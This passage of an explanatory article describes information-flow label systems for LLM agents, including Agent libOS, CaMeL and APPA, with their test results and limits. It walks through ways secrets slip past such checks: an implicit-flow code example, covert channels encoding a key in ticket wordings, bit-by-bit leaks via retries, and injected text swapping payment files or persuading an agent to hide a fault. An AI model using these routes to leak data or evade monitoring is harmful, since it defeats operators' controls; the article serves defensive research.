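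Suppose B tries to write the customer's address into C. B's capability and the other conditions may satisfy the first formula, but the second fails if the operator has set C's minimum integrity above that of customers' e-mails. A release doesn't help, because it can waive only the secrecy condition. The label reaches B if both agents run on Agent libOS and exchange tickets through its internal messages, which keep their labels.

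Zhang also has a rule for agents that acquire new tools or skills. If Aₚ is the set of actions the model can see, Rₚ is the process's rights over existing or external resources, and Δ⁺ means "grows", then

Δ⁺Aₚ ⇏ Δ⁺Rₚ

An agent's list of tools can grow without expanding its permissions or raising the task's ceiling. If agent A writes a tool named `edit_config`, the tool can appear in A's list, but a call to it fails because A has no capability for C, which the tool needs. A process does get a handle to any new object it creates, a trusted start-up package can receive rights over a new private workspace, and the operator can deliberately grant more rights.

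### The tests of Agent libOS

With Zhang's runtime, all 33 tasks in the main test passed the safety check. None of the 119 effects was unauthorised, and the runtime allowed all 119 permitted attempts. A simple tool wrapper that ran the same plans passed the safety check on 39.4% of the tasks, and 20 of its 29 effects were unauthorised. Zhang deliberately made the wrapper a weak comparison to show what happens without the runtime's checks.

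He also removed parts of the runtime one at a time. When processes did not have separate memory areas, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised, and when child processes' rights were not narrowed, 1 of 120 was. None of the 118 effects were unauthorised when the approval step was removed, so the suite gives no evidence that approval prevented unauthorised effects.

Scripts chose the actions in these tests, so the tests evaluated the checks and not any model's judgement. In a separate trial, one model completed all 12 runs of four workflows safely. Zhang cautions that the figures describe only the cases and configuration he tested. Agent libOS doesn't isolate programs as an operating system would, and an MCP server that runs as a local program can use all the rights of the account it runs under. Agent libOS also doesn't control what a trusted recipient does with data afterwards.

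Zhang does not claim a general proof of *noninterference*, the property that data can't affect any output its label forbids it to reach. Garby and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that a version of this property holds for every program written in their language.

### Labels that only rise

A join never removes a mark, so an agent that runs for a long time tends to collect all of them. Even an error message can add one, because if a program fails after reading untrusted data, the next attempt depends on that failure and inherits its label. Garby and colleagues avoid this by letting their agent practise on simulated data, which is always trusted, before it runs its program on real data.

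Another design, *APPA* (2026), confines the rise to a temporary branch of the agent. The branch reads the risky text, returns an answer in a fixed form and ends, while the parent keeps its earlier labels. B could use a branch that returns only a number from 1 to 60, though the e-mail's author could still influence which number. *APPA* reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs and task completion rates between 64.2% and 91%.

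Some tasks require putting untrusted data in a trusted place. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent has to take the amount from a document someone else wrote. Garby and colleagues' language has an `endorse` operation for this, which removes the U mark at a visible point in the program. One model completed 36 of 48 banking runs with `endorse` and 30 without it. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong with `endorse` available. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels likewise can't distinguish an honest address from a malicious one if the team tells B to apply whatever address a customer sends.

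### Releases that need a person

In Agent libOS, a one-time release covers one process, one destination, and exact versions of the data and its sources. It doesn't change the labels. If A has to send ten different secret reports to a destination that needs such releases, someone has to approve each one. *APPA* cites approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading, as a drawback of mandatory approvals.

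Raising the integrity of stored data is harder still, because it requires a capability that only the operator can issue, and the model can't request the change through its standard memory tools.

### Leaks that labels miss

Lampson's covert channels remain a problem for systems that track labels while a program runs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses an old example, which looks like this in outline:

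```python
rich = True                                 # line 1
low = True                                  # line 2
if balance > limit: low = False             # line 3
if low: rich = False                        # line 4
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich")       # line 5
```

The balance is secret. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when it runs an assignment to that variable that depends on a secret, but not when the program skips the assignment.

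| | Balance above the limit | Balance at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| After line 3 | `low` is false and marked secret | `low` is true and unmarked |
| After line 4 | `rich` is still true and unmarked | `rich` is false and unmarked |
| Line 5 | sends the e-mail | does nothing |

`rich` never gets a mark, yet its final value reveals whether the balance is above the limit.

They found a second leak in CaMeL's loop for rerunning failed programs, which runs outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret bit by bit. Their own agent runs its loop inside the tracked language. Their theorem still allows a small leak, because whether a program finishes can reveal information.

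A can also leak data through its choice among harmless messages. If A may file tickets only in one of 16 preset wordings, each ticket can carry four bits, so 32 tickets are enough to leak a 128-bit key. A runtime can label the choice itself as secret, but then A can't file any ticket in a public queue after reading the key.

### Text the model has already read

Deleting the customer's e-mail from N doesn't remove it from A's context, where it can affect work on unrelated tasks. Agent libOS keeps the e-mail's label on A's later output even if the model seems to have ignored the text. The team can start a fresh copy of A, but the e-mail's influence returns if the old copy's summaries or memories carry over. If they carry over as plain text, the label is also lost.

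Correct labels don't stop hostile text from influencing a model. Zhang acknowledges that it can change the model's plan, waste its budget or lead it to a harmful action that the policy permits. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' actions, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence and not only from content. For example, an e-mail might persuade A not to report an urgent fault, and a flow check can't catch this because A sends nothing.

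Data can also lose its label when it passes through a person. Someone on the team may read the customer's new address in A's summary and type it into C. If the runtime records that person as the source, C will accept the address as trusted.
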